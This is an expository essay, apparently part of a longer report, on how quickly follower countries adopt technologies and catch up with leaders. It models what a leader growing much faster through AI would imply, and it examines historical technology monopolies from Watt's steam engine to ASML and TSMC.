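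Differences in capacity become larger differences in income because investors put more money where it earns more. Clark and Feenstra show this with a standard model of production. If land is ignored and investors can move capital freely until it earns the same return everywhere, a country's output per worker is proportional to

A^(1/(1 − α))

where A is the efficiency with which it uses labour and capital, and α is capital's share of income, usually about a third. The exponent is then 1.5. A country that is twice as efficient as another would produce twice as much per worker with the same equipment. But the higher returns attract more equipment, which raises the gap to 2.8 times.

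One estimate, which allows for differences in land, is that Britain in 1910 was 4.4 times as efficient as India and had 8 times its income per head. The economist Robert Lucas had earlier calculated that if India were as efficient as the United States and lacked only capital, an investment there would earn 58 times the American return, and nobody would invest in America.

Capital moves less freely than in the model, which leaves out risks that real investors face. But the model explains how a leading country can let everyone buy its machines and still get further ahead in income. New machines are worth more to countries that can run them well, so those countries attract the investment to buy more of them. The same multiplier helps a follower that learns to run its machines well. In the model, a country that doubles its efficiency nearly triples its output per worker, even if it invents nothing.

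## How quickly followers catch up when progress speeds up

A country that learns to run its machines well still has to catch up with a leader that keeps improving. American income per head grew by a little under 2 percent a year between 1820 and 2000, and during that time some countries caught up while others fell further behind. If AI made the leader grow ten times as fast, the size of its lead would depend on how much faster followers learned. The best evidence on how fast followers learn comes from data on when countries adopted a technology and how much they then used it.

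### Reading a lag off a curve

Suppose we plot a country's telephone use over time on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the page are equal percentage increases. The curve rises steeply at first and then settles into slower, steady growth. It has roughly the same shape in most countries, but its position varies. If telephones arrived thirty years later in one country than in another, its curve lies thirty years further to the right, and this shift is the adoption lag. The curve lies lower if a country uses few telephones for an economy of its size. That downward shift is the gap in intensity of use.

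In simplified form, the curve is

log of use = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The height a differs between countries, while b and c are the same everywhere for a given technology. The last term grows at a rate of c divided by the number of years since adoption. If c is 1, it adds 20 percent a year to growth five years after adoption, 5 percent after twenty years and 2 percent after fifty. Growth that is slowing down sharply is therefore a sign of recent adoption, and economists can estimate the date even when the data start some years later.

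*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) applies this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries. For steam and motor ships, a 2008 draft of the paper estimates adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These dates come from the shape of each country's curve, not from shipping registers. Japan's curve starts later than Argentina's but lies higher, which means Japan adopted the ships later and then used them more. The curve fits Japan's data poorly because the Second World War destroyed almost its entire merchant fleet.

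### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

Three studies have used versions of this method.

| | Comin and Hobijn | Comin and Mestieri | Fink and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technologies | 15 | 25 | 31 |
| Countries | 166 | 139 | 139 |
| Average adoption lag | 45 years | 42 years | 41 years |
| Intensity of use in poorer countries, relative to rich ones | Not estimated | 47% | 53% |

The third study is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, which WIPO published in 2026. All three studies rely heavily on the same historical database, so the close agreement between their averages is weaker evidence than it seems.

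Adoption lags have shortened a great deal. In their draft, Comin and Hobijn found that the average country's lag in adopting a technology was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after it, so computers and post-war globalisation can't have started it. They add that the trend "cannot go on forever", since a lag can't stay below zero.

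Comin and Mestieri fitted separate trends for Western and other countries. Their trend lines imply these values for technologies of different ages:

| Year of invention | 1820 | 1900 | 1983 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption lag, Western countries | 37 years | 20 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag, other countries | 79 years | 34 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 37% | 24% |

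The difference in adoption lags between Western countries and the rest fell from 42 years to about 3, while the gap in intensity of use widened. Comin and Mestieri used these trends in a model of economic growth to estimate how much of the Great Divergence they explain. In the model, Western incomes rise 2.95-fold relative to the rest between 1820 and 2000, about three quarters of the actual increase. Differences in adoption lags account for half of the widening in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, the shrinking difference in lags helped poorer countries, but the growing gap in intensity more than offset this.

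Fink and colleagues think the gap in intensity between developing and advanced economies may now be closing. Among technologies invented before 1990, intensity in developing economies relative to advanced ones fell by about 0.3 percent with each later year of invention. Among those invented since 1990, it rose by 1.2 percent with each later year, but this group contains only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks.

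### How much depends on the model and the choice of technologies

For those three networks, Fink and colleagues put intensity in developing economies at 110, 98 and 135 percent of the advanced level. These figures are based on the number of people who live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. For mobile phones themselves, they put intensity at only 43 percent, and for the internet at 44 percent. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from measuring coverage instead of use. For 5G, even coverage is very unequal. WIPO reports that 12 percent of Africans had access to it in 2023, compared with 74 percent of Europeans.

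Catch-up may also depend on what people use a technology for. Kenny and Yang, who updated the same database, found strong convergence in consumer technologies but slower and only partial convergence in production technologies. A country can therefore come close to the leader in phones and televisions while its factories remain far behind.

The average lag for recent technologies is uncertain too. Fink and colleagues report in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The only post-2000 technologies in their sample are 3G and 4G, with estimated lags of 7 and 2 years. Other modern technologies spread much more slowly, with average lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars, though the electric car figure is counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, built long before anyone could buy a competitive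 model.

Recent technologies also look fast partly because slow adopters are not yet in the data. A technology invented in 2009, for example, is too new to have a forty-year lag. Mobile phones are a fairer test, because they date from 1973 and slow countries have had decades to adopt them. Their average lag is 14 years, compared with 51 for the telephone, so much of the acceleration is probably real.

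All three studies discard many estimates. Fink and colleagues could use only 57 percent of their country-technology pairs, and only 23 of 110 for 2G. The method fails when the data cover just the flat part of the curve, or when the curve bends the wrong way, as it did in some African countries after decolonisation or civil war. The remaining sample is therefore not random. The researchers also keep estimates that put adoption up to ten years before invention, to allow for error. That margin is reasonable for steamships, but for 4G it is five times the average lag, and at least a tenth of the countries in the sample have an estimated adoption date before 4G was invented.

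Estimates of intensity are less robust than estimates of lags. Comin and Mestieri put the average intensity of tractor use at 30 percent of the Western level, using data from 87 countries. Fink and colleagues use nearly the same method on 86 countries and get 57 percent. The two studies' average lags for tractors are much closer, at 57 and 65 years.

Comin and Mestieri tested their main assumption, that a technology's curve has the same shape everywhere. They could not reject it statistically in 94 percent of cases, though noisy data make any assumption hard to reject. They also re-estimated the trends in several other ways, and each time lags converged and intensity diverged. The evidence for these two trends up to the 1980s is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular average, and much stronger than the evidence for the recent reversal.

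### Countries that caught up and countries that did not

Catch-up growth is the fast growth of a country that adopts techniques others have already developed. The table shows how quickly income per head doubled in the early leaders and in some countries that followed them.

| | Period | Average growth of income per head | Years to double at that pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 1700–1870 | 0.48% | 145 |
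| United States | 1820–2000 | 1.8% | 40 |
| Japan | 1870–1980 | About 2.7% | About 26 |
| South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | 1960–1995 | About 6% | 12 |
| China | 1982–2000 | 6–7% | 10–12 |

The British rate comes from Broadberry. The figures for Japan and China are rough calculations from their positions relative to other countries. Because these countries started from different incomes, comparing them from the same starting income is more informative. Comin and colleagues calculate that China in 1982 had the same income per head as the United States in 1820, and that it grew as much in the next 18 years as the United States had in 74. Ireland grew as much in the 50 years from 1950 to 2000 as the United States had in 93. Over the same 50 years, Taiwan cut its lag by more than 106 years.

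Japan started much earlier. Comin and Hobijn put its income per head in 1870 at 42 percent of the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 1980 Japan was 26 percent above that average and level with Britain. It had adopted steamships as late as Latin America did, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies sooner than most rich countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore went through a similar change later. They were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they have adopted those invented since about as fast as the OECD.

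Economists disagree about how much of this growth came from technology. Alwyn Young attributes most of it to investment and extra labour, and estimates that Singapore's efficiency fell by 0.7 percent a year. Chang-Tai Hsieh estimates that it rose by 2.2 percent a year. The dispute is partly about accounting, because a new machine is both an investment and a way of importing technology. If statisticians count a better machine as more capital, their measure of efficiency leaves out the improvement.

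Many countries did not catch up. Argentina and Chile were among the richest countries in the late nineteenth century, and Latin America adopted technologies from before 1950 faster than the average country, but it has adopted later ones more slowly. Zimbabwe, Mozambique and Ecuador fell at least two decades further behind the United States in income between 1950 and 2000, which means that in fifty years they achieved at most thirty years' worth of American growth. In 2000 most of sub-Saharan Africa was still poorer than the United States had been in 1820.

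Adopting technology sooner was not enough to lift these countries out of poverty. Sub-Saharan Africa got the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the newest technologies only one or two years later, yet it remained poor. Since the mid-1990s, however, poorer countries have tended to grow faster than richer ones, according to research by Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian that Fink and colleagues cite. Fink and colleagues note that this coincides with the spread of digital technology but don't claim that one caused the other.

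### What happens when the leader speeds up

Nearly all of this catching up took place while the leader was growing at around 2 percent a year. In 1966, the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a follower improves faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy. A simple model based on this idea shows what faster growth could change.

Let z be the natural logarithm of the leader's productivity as a multiple of the follower's. The leader's productivity grows at a rate g, which widens the gap. Each year the follower closes a fraction λ of it. The gap therefore changes at the rate

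dz/dt = g − λz

The gap z settles at g/λ, where λz equals g, and the leader is then e^(g/λ) times as productive as the follower. From that point both grow at the rate g, and the follower needs z/g = 1/λ years to reach the leader's present level. In the long run, the lead in years depends only on how fast the follower learns, while the lead in productivity also depends on how fast the leader grows.

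The last column below applies the result to a country that starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share. The calculation treats all other countries as one follower and keeps populations constant.

| Leader's growth (g) | Fraction of the gap closed each year (λ) | Lead in time | Leader's productivity as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
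| 2% | 0.04 | 25 years | 1.65 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 25 years | 148 | 97% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 8.3 years | 5.3 | 52% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 1.65 | 25% |

If the leader grows ten times as fast and followers learn no faster (the second row of the table), the leader ends up with almost the whole world economy. If followers learn three times as fast (the third row), the leader still ends up just past Davidson's threshold of half of world output. If they learn ten times as fast (the fourth row), the leader's share doesn't change. When Kokotajlo corrected his argument about hoarded ideas, he in effect moved from the second row towards the fourth.

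These are long-run values, and a burst of growth might end before the gap reaches them. If g jumps from 2 to 20 percent and λ stays at 0.04, the leader is 3.7 times as productive as the follower after five years and 7.3 times after ten, when its share of world output would be about 60 percent. If λ also rises to 0.12, the leader is 3.7 times as productive after ten years, and its share would be about 43 percent.

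Measuring the follower's lag by how many years ago the leader was at the same level would be misleading during such a burst. Ten years after the jump, with λ still at 0.04, the follower would have just passed the level the leader had reached when the burst began. Its lag would have fallen from 25 years to 10, even though the productivity gap had more than quadrupled. The lag would then gradually return to 25 years. A shrinking lag in years is therefore weak evidence of catching up if the leader has recently sped up.

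The model gives every follower the same λ, but in 2000 the United States was 14 years ahead of France and 60 years ahead of Mexico. If both countries had settled at their long-run gaps, λ would be about 0.07 for France and 0.017 for Mexico. The causes of low productivity in follower countries, such as weak skills and institutions, would appear in the model as a low λ. The model also implies that every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, but Zimbabwe and Mozambique did not.

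### The one tenfold acceleration on record

The industrial revolution is the closest historical test. Comin and Mestieri simulate it as a rise in growth at the technological frontier from 0.2 to 2 percent a year. In one simulation, they keep adoption lags and intensity of use at their early levels. Countries outside the West wait about 80 years to benefit from the new technologies, and the income gap grows 2.1-fold by 2000.

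The simple model gives almost the same answer. Non-Western countries adopted technologies about 42.5 years later than Western countries did. An extra 1.8 percent of growth a year over 42.5 years adds 0.77 to the logarithm of the gap, which multiplies the gap by 2.15.

In another simulation, Comin and Mestieri let adoption lags shrink as they did in reality but hold intensity constant. The income gap in 2000 is then almost the same as in 1820, so lags eventually shrank enough to offset a tenfold acceleration. But this took most of two centuries, and in 1900 the simulated gap was 16 percent wider than in 1820. In reality intensity diverged, and the income gap nearly quadrupled.

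This history supports both sides. Followers' lags can shorten when growth becomes much faster, as Hanson would expect, but they shortened slowly enough for the leading countries to conquer much of the world in the meantime.

### Evidence that followers learn faster than they used to

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) estimated how fast countries converge in their use of about 115 technologies. For each one, they tested whether countries that used it less in one year increased their use faster in the next. On average, followers closed about 4 percent of the gap a year, which is the source of the 0.04 value for λ. At that rate, a country closes half the gap in about 17 years.

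Followers caught up nearly three times as fast in technologies developed after 1925 (6.7 percent a year) as in older ones (2.4 percent). In the extreme case of mobile phones, the United States had about 1,100 times as many per head as China in 1990, but only about 7 times as many in 2000. By contrast, China took more than 80 years to reach the number of telephones per head that the United States had in 1910, and India took 90.

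The increase was not steady, however. The last column below shows the lead in time that each speed would imply in the simple model.

| Date of invention | Average share of the gap closed each year | Implied lead in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1925 | 2.4% | 42 years |
| 1926–1950 | 5.5% | 18 years |
| 1951–1975 | 8.7% | 11 years |
| 1976–2000 | 3.8% | 26 years |

The choice of technologies affects these figures too. Medical procedures and equipment make up 49 of the 115 technologies, and most of the medical data cover only rich countries. But Comin and colleagues also found faster convergence after 1925 among the technologies with worldwide data, so the medical ones can't fully explain it.

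Patents are further evidence that knowledge travels faster. WIPO reports that the time before an invention receives its first citation in a foreign patent has halved in fifty years. In 1988 citations from abroad took 12 percent longer than domestic ones, but by 2020 the difference had almost disappeared. Countries still differ greatly in their ability to build on foreign inventions. WIPO estimates that the United States reuses 70 percent of new Chinese combinations of technologies within five years, while China reuses less than 5 percent of American ones.

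### Why faster learning in the past may not be enough

Comin and Hobijn's model gives a theoretical reason to expect learning to keep pace with the leader, because a technology in the model becomes cheaper to adopt as it falls further behind the best one available. Suppose firms in a poor country adopt a machine once it is about 40 percent less productive than the newest design. If designs improve by 2 percent a year, the firms wait about 25 years. If designs improve by 20 percent a year, they wait two and a half years. The lead in years therefore shrinks by the same factor as the leader's growth rate rises, as in the last row of the table of growth rates.

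But this result comes from an assumption about costs that Comin and Hobijn chose partly because it makes steady growth possible in their model. The historical data don't confirm it. Growth at the frontier has been roughly constant for about 150 years, so faster frontier growth can't explain why followers sped up during that time. More likely causes are cheaper communication, more schooling and more trade, and none of these necessarily follows from faster growth by the leader.

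The 4 percent figure also describes convergence in the use of one technology at a time. Comin and colleagues point out that a country can catch up in every existing technology and still not catch up overall if it starts behind in each new one. If new technologies arrive faster, a follower is in the early stage of catching up on more of them at once, and its overall gap widens unless it also learns each one faster. The historical improvement, a little under threefold, would fall well short of the tenfold increase needed to keep the gap constant at 20 percent growth.

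Some parts of learning could speed up much more than others. Suppose that 20 years of a 25-year lead come from understanding and copying designs, and the other 5 from getting permits, building power lines and training workers. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the lead falls to 7 years. At 20 percent annual growth, the leader would then be about four times as productive as the follower.

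The leader needs permits, power lines and trained workers too, so if these can't be supplied faster, it may never reach 20 percent growth. Followers are most at risk from delays that only the leader has found a way around. Such delays can differ widely between countries that have the same technology. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80 percent of the cropland in the United States but only five in South Africa, the follower, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process.

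## Single firms and projects that held a technology alone

The spread of cotton mills and telephones is weak evidence about what happens when a technology has only one owner. In a few cases, one firm, a small group of firms or a single government project had an important technology almost to itself. These holders had a better chance than most of dominating everyone else. Unlike Engelbart's team, they finished working products and for years kept most others from making them.

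| Holder | How exclusive | How long | What ended it | Holder's share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boulton and Watt, efficient steam engines | Legal monopoly in Britain, with some pirates | 1769–1800 | The patent expired | Negligible |
| German dye firms | Half the world market by 1870, about 85% by 1900 | Until 1914 | War, then seized patents | Under 0.1% |
| United States, atomic bomb | Complete | 1945–1949 | Soviet test | Nothing sold |
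| ASML, extreme-ultraviolet machines | Complete | Since 2019 | Still holds | About 0.03% |
| TSMC, contract chipmaking | 72.5% of sales in 2026 | Technical lead since about 2018 | Still holds | 0.09–0.16% |

### Watt's patent and the Cornish engines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines but wasted fuel, because every stroke heated and then cooled the same cylinder. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, a second vessel in which the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. Parliament later extended the patent to 1800.

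*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) tracks the engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal.

| Engine | Duty (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Newcomen's, as John Smeaton improved it | 7–10 |
| Watt's, early | 18 |
| Watt's, fully developed | 26 |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1821 | 47 |
| Best Cornish engines, by 1844 | Over 100 |

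Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton found their first large market in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal came by sea from Wales and was expensive. They put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801. Although a patent protected their engine, they charged each mine only a third of what it saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. If the new engine raised the work done per bushel of coal from 10 million to 26 million foot-pounds, a mine that would have spent £1,000 a year on coal spent about £385. It paid Boulton and Watt £205 of the £615 saving and kept £410.

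Mine owners came to resent the payments, and local engineers resented the patent, which covered most improvements they could think of. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower built an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders, but Boulton and Watt refused to license their invention and obstructed his work. Some mines installed engines that infringed the patent. Boulton and Watt won in court in 1799, a year before the patent expired, and Cornish mines never ordered another engine from them.

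The mines stopped paying after that and let their engines deteriorate for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published the design and duty of each engine. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure pumping engine in Cornwall and let anyone copy it. Efficiency then rose steadily through many small changes that nobody could credit to one person. Nuvolari gives several reasons for this sharing. Engineers had little theory to guide them and learned most from comparing engines. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they gained when the whole district improved. A good published result also helped an engineer win his next commission. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852.

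Historians disagree about whether Watt's patent slowed progress. Nuvolari thinks the patent did a great deal of harm. A Mises Daily article presenting the case of the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine suggests that Watt's use of the law may have set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, reply that high-pressure steam came late for other reasons, including a widespread belief that it was too dangerous, and that the patent may even have hastened its arrival. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, uses new archival material to argue that Watt and his partner went to court reluctantly and were eventually willing to license.

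The dates don't settle whether Watt's patent held back the steam engine. Trevithick patented a high-pressure engine in 1802, soon after Watt's monopoly ended, as critics of the patent would expect. But Cornish pumping engines didn't start improving until 1811, so the end of the patent was not enough by itself. They improved quickly once engineers began to publish their results.

Boulton and Watt's monopoly was small because anyone could still build Newcomen's type of steam engine. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) counts 496 Watt engines by 1800, probably no more than a quarter of the steam engines Britain had built by then. Steam's large effect on the economy came decades after their monopoly ended.

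### German dyes

The German hold on synthetic dyes was more valuable, though several competing firms shared it. An English student, William Henry Perkin, made the first synthetic dye by accident in 1856, and British and French firms led the industry for the next eight years. Germany had about half the world market by 1870 and 85 percent by 1900, according to Murmann's *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*. Other estimates range from 75 to 90 percent, with the highest including German-owned plants abroad.

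Murmann attributes Germany's success in the dye industry to a network of chemists who moved between university laboratories and firms such as Bayer, BASF and Hoechst. New dyes came out of the university laboratories, so a firm without ties to the best professors fell behind. The network also lobbied for patent laws and university funding that suited the industry. Raw materials and the size of the home market can't explain why Britain lost the industry to Germany, because Britain had the advantage in both.

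The First World War cut German firms off from many of their customers, and a week before the armistice the US Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents. Between 1919 and 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, use these events to test what happens when a follower gets legal access to a leader's inventions.

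Moser and Voena divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, of which 336 received at least one licence, and counted American inventors' patents in each from 1875 to 1939. Tariffs and better scientific education affected all the fields, so a difference between licensed and unlicensed fields should mostly reflect the licences. After the war, American inventors took out 0.151 more patents a year in a licensed field than in the others. That is an increase of nearly 25 percent relative to the average of 0.619, though the headline estimate is 20 percent. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no such increase.

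American firms chose which patents to license and may have picked fields where demand was already growing. But the results were broadly similar when the analysis used the number of confiscated patents available in each field instead of the number that firms licensed.

The gains took eight or nine years to arrive in full and reached nearly 60 percent in the 1930s. One reason for the delay is that the patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. BASF had withheld critical details from its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and American firms needed almost a decade to copy it. Du Pont's experience also suggests that firms learned by doing, since the licences it held had about four times as much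 effect on its inventions as licences held by others.

Seizing German patents helped Germany's followers, but Germany kept its skills and continued to invent. Its firms were patenting in the United States again in the 1920s, and Baten, Bianchi and Moser find that invention in Germany was 28 percent higher in fields where the Americans had licensed German patents.

The dye industry was also too small to raise a whole economy's output much. It probably made up well under 1 percent of German output, and Germany produced 8.7 percent of world output in 1913.

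The larger gains from chemistry came later and went mainly to the United States. Landau and Rosenberg argue in *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries* that a laboratory discovery tells a firm very little about how to produce something cheaply by the ton. Chemical engineers work that out by designing plants and comparing the costs of different ways of running them. American engineers learned to run large, continuous processes by refining oil, which the United States had in abundance and Germany, Britain and France lacked. They then used the same methods to make other chemicals.

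Larger plants were cheaper to build per ton of capacity. As a rule of thumb, capital costs rise by only 60 percent of the increase in capacity, so a plant twice as large costs 1.6 times as much, or a fifth less per ton. American firms tended to build a large plant first and look for buyers afterwards. Most European countries had markets too small for this, and their chemists had trained on coal. This is only a partial explanation, since Landau and Rosenberg themselves call the Haber-Bosch process, a German achievement, the first great milestone of chemical engineering. Germany had the skill but lacked the oil and the market, and its position in dyes gave it no control over either.

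### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it first tested one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bomb, cost about $2 billion, or less than 1 percent of one year's American output, and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

The best known of the project's Soviet spies, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the Los Alamos laboratory, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It couldn't save more because the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and its first production reactor started up only in 1948. The American government also published a general account of how the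 project had worked, days after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb was possible.

The design of the atomic bomb leaked almost at once, but the Soviet Union took four years to repeat the industrial effort. Shortly before the first Soviet test in 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for one was mid-1953. A leader that relied on this estimate when planning to use its monopoly would have overestimated how much time it had.

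The atomic monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little power over the Soviet Union. While it lasted, communists took control of Czechoslovakia, and the Soviets blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The Americans and British responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

The United States had very few atomic bombs, about 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Teams had to assemble each one by hand, and only specially modified aircraft could carry them. The Soviet army in Europe was much larger than the forces facing it. In 1949 an American military committee studied a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities and concluded that it would destroy perhaps 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without forcing a surrender or stopping the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

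The American government also didn't want to try. It had just demobilised most of its forces, and its citizens didn't want another war. A few people argued for attacking, or threatening to attack, before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. In 1946 the government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

If the shortage of bombs was the main obstacle to American domination, a longer monopoly might have ended differently, because the United States had about 300 bombs by 1950. If the main obstacle was the government's reluctance, a more ruthless government might have acted even with few bombs. The case shows that a four-year monopoly on a seemingly decisive weapon doesn't automatically bring domination, but it is much weaker evidence that no government could have achieved it.

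The atomic bomb did not make the United States richer. The country's share of world output peaked around 1950 for reasons unrelated to the bomb.

### ASML and TSMC

ASML is the only company that makes commercial machines for printing chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chipmakers print circuits by shining patterned light onto silicon, and EUV light can print the finest ones. Each machine costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It produces the light by hitting drops of molten tin with lasers 50,000 times a second, and focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines reached the market only in 2019.

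ASML could not have developed its EUV machines alone. It relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 components (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). The German firm Zeiss makes the optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. ASML bought Cymer, its light source supplier, in 2013. ASML's customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it to keep the work going through more than a decade without commercial production. Canon and Nikon had also made earlier generations of machines, but they never brought an EUV machine to market.

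TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for designers such as Nvidia and Apple, has a less complete hold. It took a record 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung was next with 5.9 percent, and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). TSMC has led contract manufacturing for decades, but Intel made more advanced chips until about 2018. TSMC can't make its best chips without ASML, and ASML needs TSMC both as a customer and as a place to test its machines.

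China is trying hard to end ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, partly because export controls keep it from buying them. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, according to people Reuters interviewed. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts salvaged from older machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, largely because the team couldn't match Zeiss's optics. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

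The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October. Commercial machines need several hundred watts. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years, but experts doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). One of these experts suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless.

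China is closer to catching up on the previous generation of machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines, an advanced type. But James puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. UBS analysts expect Chinese production lines to use domestic immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

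Low and colleagues forecast China's progress from ASML's history. They judge the Shenzhen prototype to be about as good as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial production of a more advanced generation of chips with EUV machines 12 to 14 years later, in 2020. Counting the same interval from 2025, China would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039. They also make a forecast from the start of each effort. The industry took 23 years from 1997, and China began in earnest in 2015 or 2021, so it would reach the same stage between 2038 and 2044.

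Both methods assume that a follower needs as long as the leader did. South Korea's incomes rose much faster than America's had from the same level, so this assumption could easily understate how fast China will catch up. Chinese engineers already know that tin works better than xenon, which ASML tried first. They also have former ASML staff, heavy state funding and AI tools that ASML lacked. On the other hand, China's suppliers are weaker than Zeiss and Trumpf, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to risk production on domestic machines. Low and colleagues offer their dates as a starting point, to be adjusted for these factors.

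### How much of the world economy one firm has held

To compare a firm with a country, we need the firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. World output is the sum of everyone's value added. Comparing sales with world output makes firms look too large, because a shop's sales include the work of farmers and factories. A firm's market value is even more misleading, since it reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while output covers one year's production.

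Firms rarely publish their value added, but it lies between their operating profit and their sales. TSMC had sales of $46.7 billion and an operating margin of 58.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). At that pace, its value added is between $110 billion and $187 billion a year, or 0.09 to 0.16 percent of world output in 2025. The table compares this range with rough estimates, based on annual accounts, for some of the largest firms of other periods.

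| Firm | Basis of the estimate | Share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Steel, 1902 | Pay plus earnings, about $250 million | About 0.2% |
| General Motors, 1955 | About half of its $12.4 billion sales | About 0.4% |
| Saudi Aramco, 2022 | Between $305 billion profit and $604 billion sales | 0.3–0.6% |
| TSMC, late 2026 | Between profit and sales | 0.09–0.16% |

The two older estimates use the American share of world output at common prices and the others use market exchange rates, so small differences between them mean little. No firm in the table reached 1 percent of world output. Aramco would have had to grow more than 160-fold, with no growth elsewhere, to produce as much as the rest of the world combined, which is why Davidson's single-company scenario relies on self-replicating machines.

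Firms can also gain power through conquest. The East India Company conquered most of India, which produced 16 percent of world output in 1820. No other private firm has come so close to ruling a large part of the world economy. The British government gradually took control of the company and in 1858 replaced it as India's ruler. A firm that produces a small share of output can therefore still gain political control, though the company kept that control only as long as its own government allowed.

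### What made a hold last

Unwritten knowledge protected these holders better than patents did. Watt's legal monopoly ended on a fixed date, and Congress took Germany's patents with a single law. But American chemists then needed most of a decade to learn what those German patents left out. People who have such knowledge can still take it elsewhere. Slater's mill depended on what he knew, and China's prototype depended in much the same way on former ASML engineers.

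A product with many linked parts is harder to copy because a rival has to master all of them. Suppose a machine has twenty critical parts, and a rival has a 90 percent chance of mastering each within ten years, independently of the others. Its chance of mastering all twenty in that time is only 12 percent. A rival that can buy some of the parts has much better odds, which is why China salvages old machines for parts.

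High upfront costs keep out commercial rivals. A second EUV company would have to spend billions over many years to win part of a market that ASML already serves. A government that wants the technology badly enough can spend the money anyway. The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in four years, even though the bomb also required enormous spending, many linked processes and a lot of practical skill. The Soviets, however, only needed bombs that worked, whereas a chipmaking machine has to run day after day at a cost its customers can bear. ASML's monopoly may therefore last longer than the American atomic monopoly did, even against an equally determined government.

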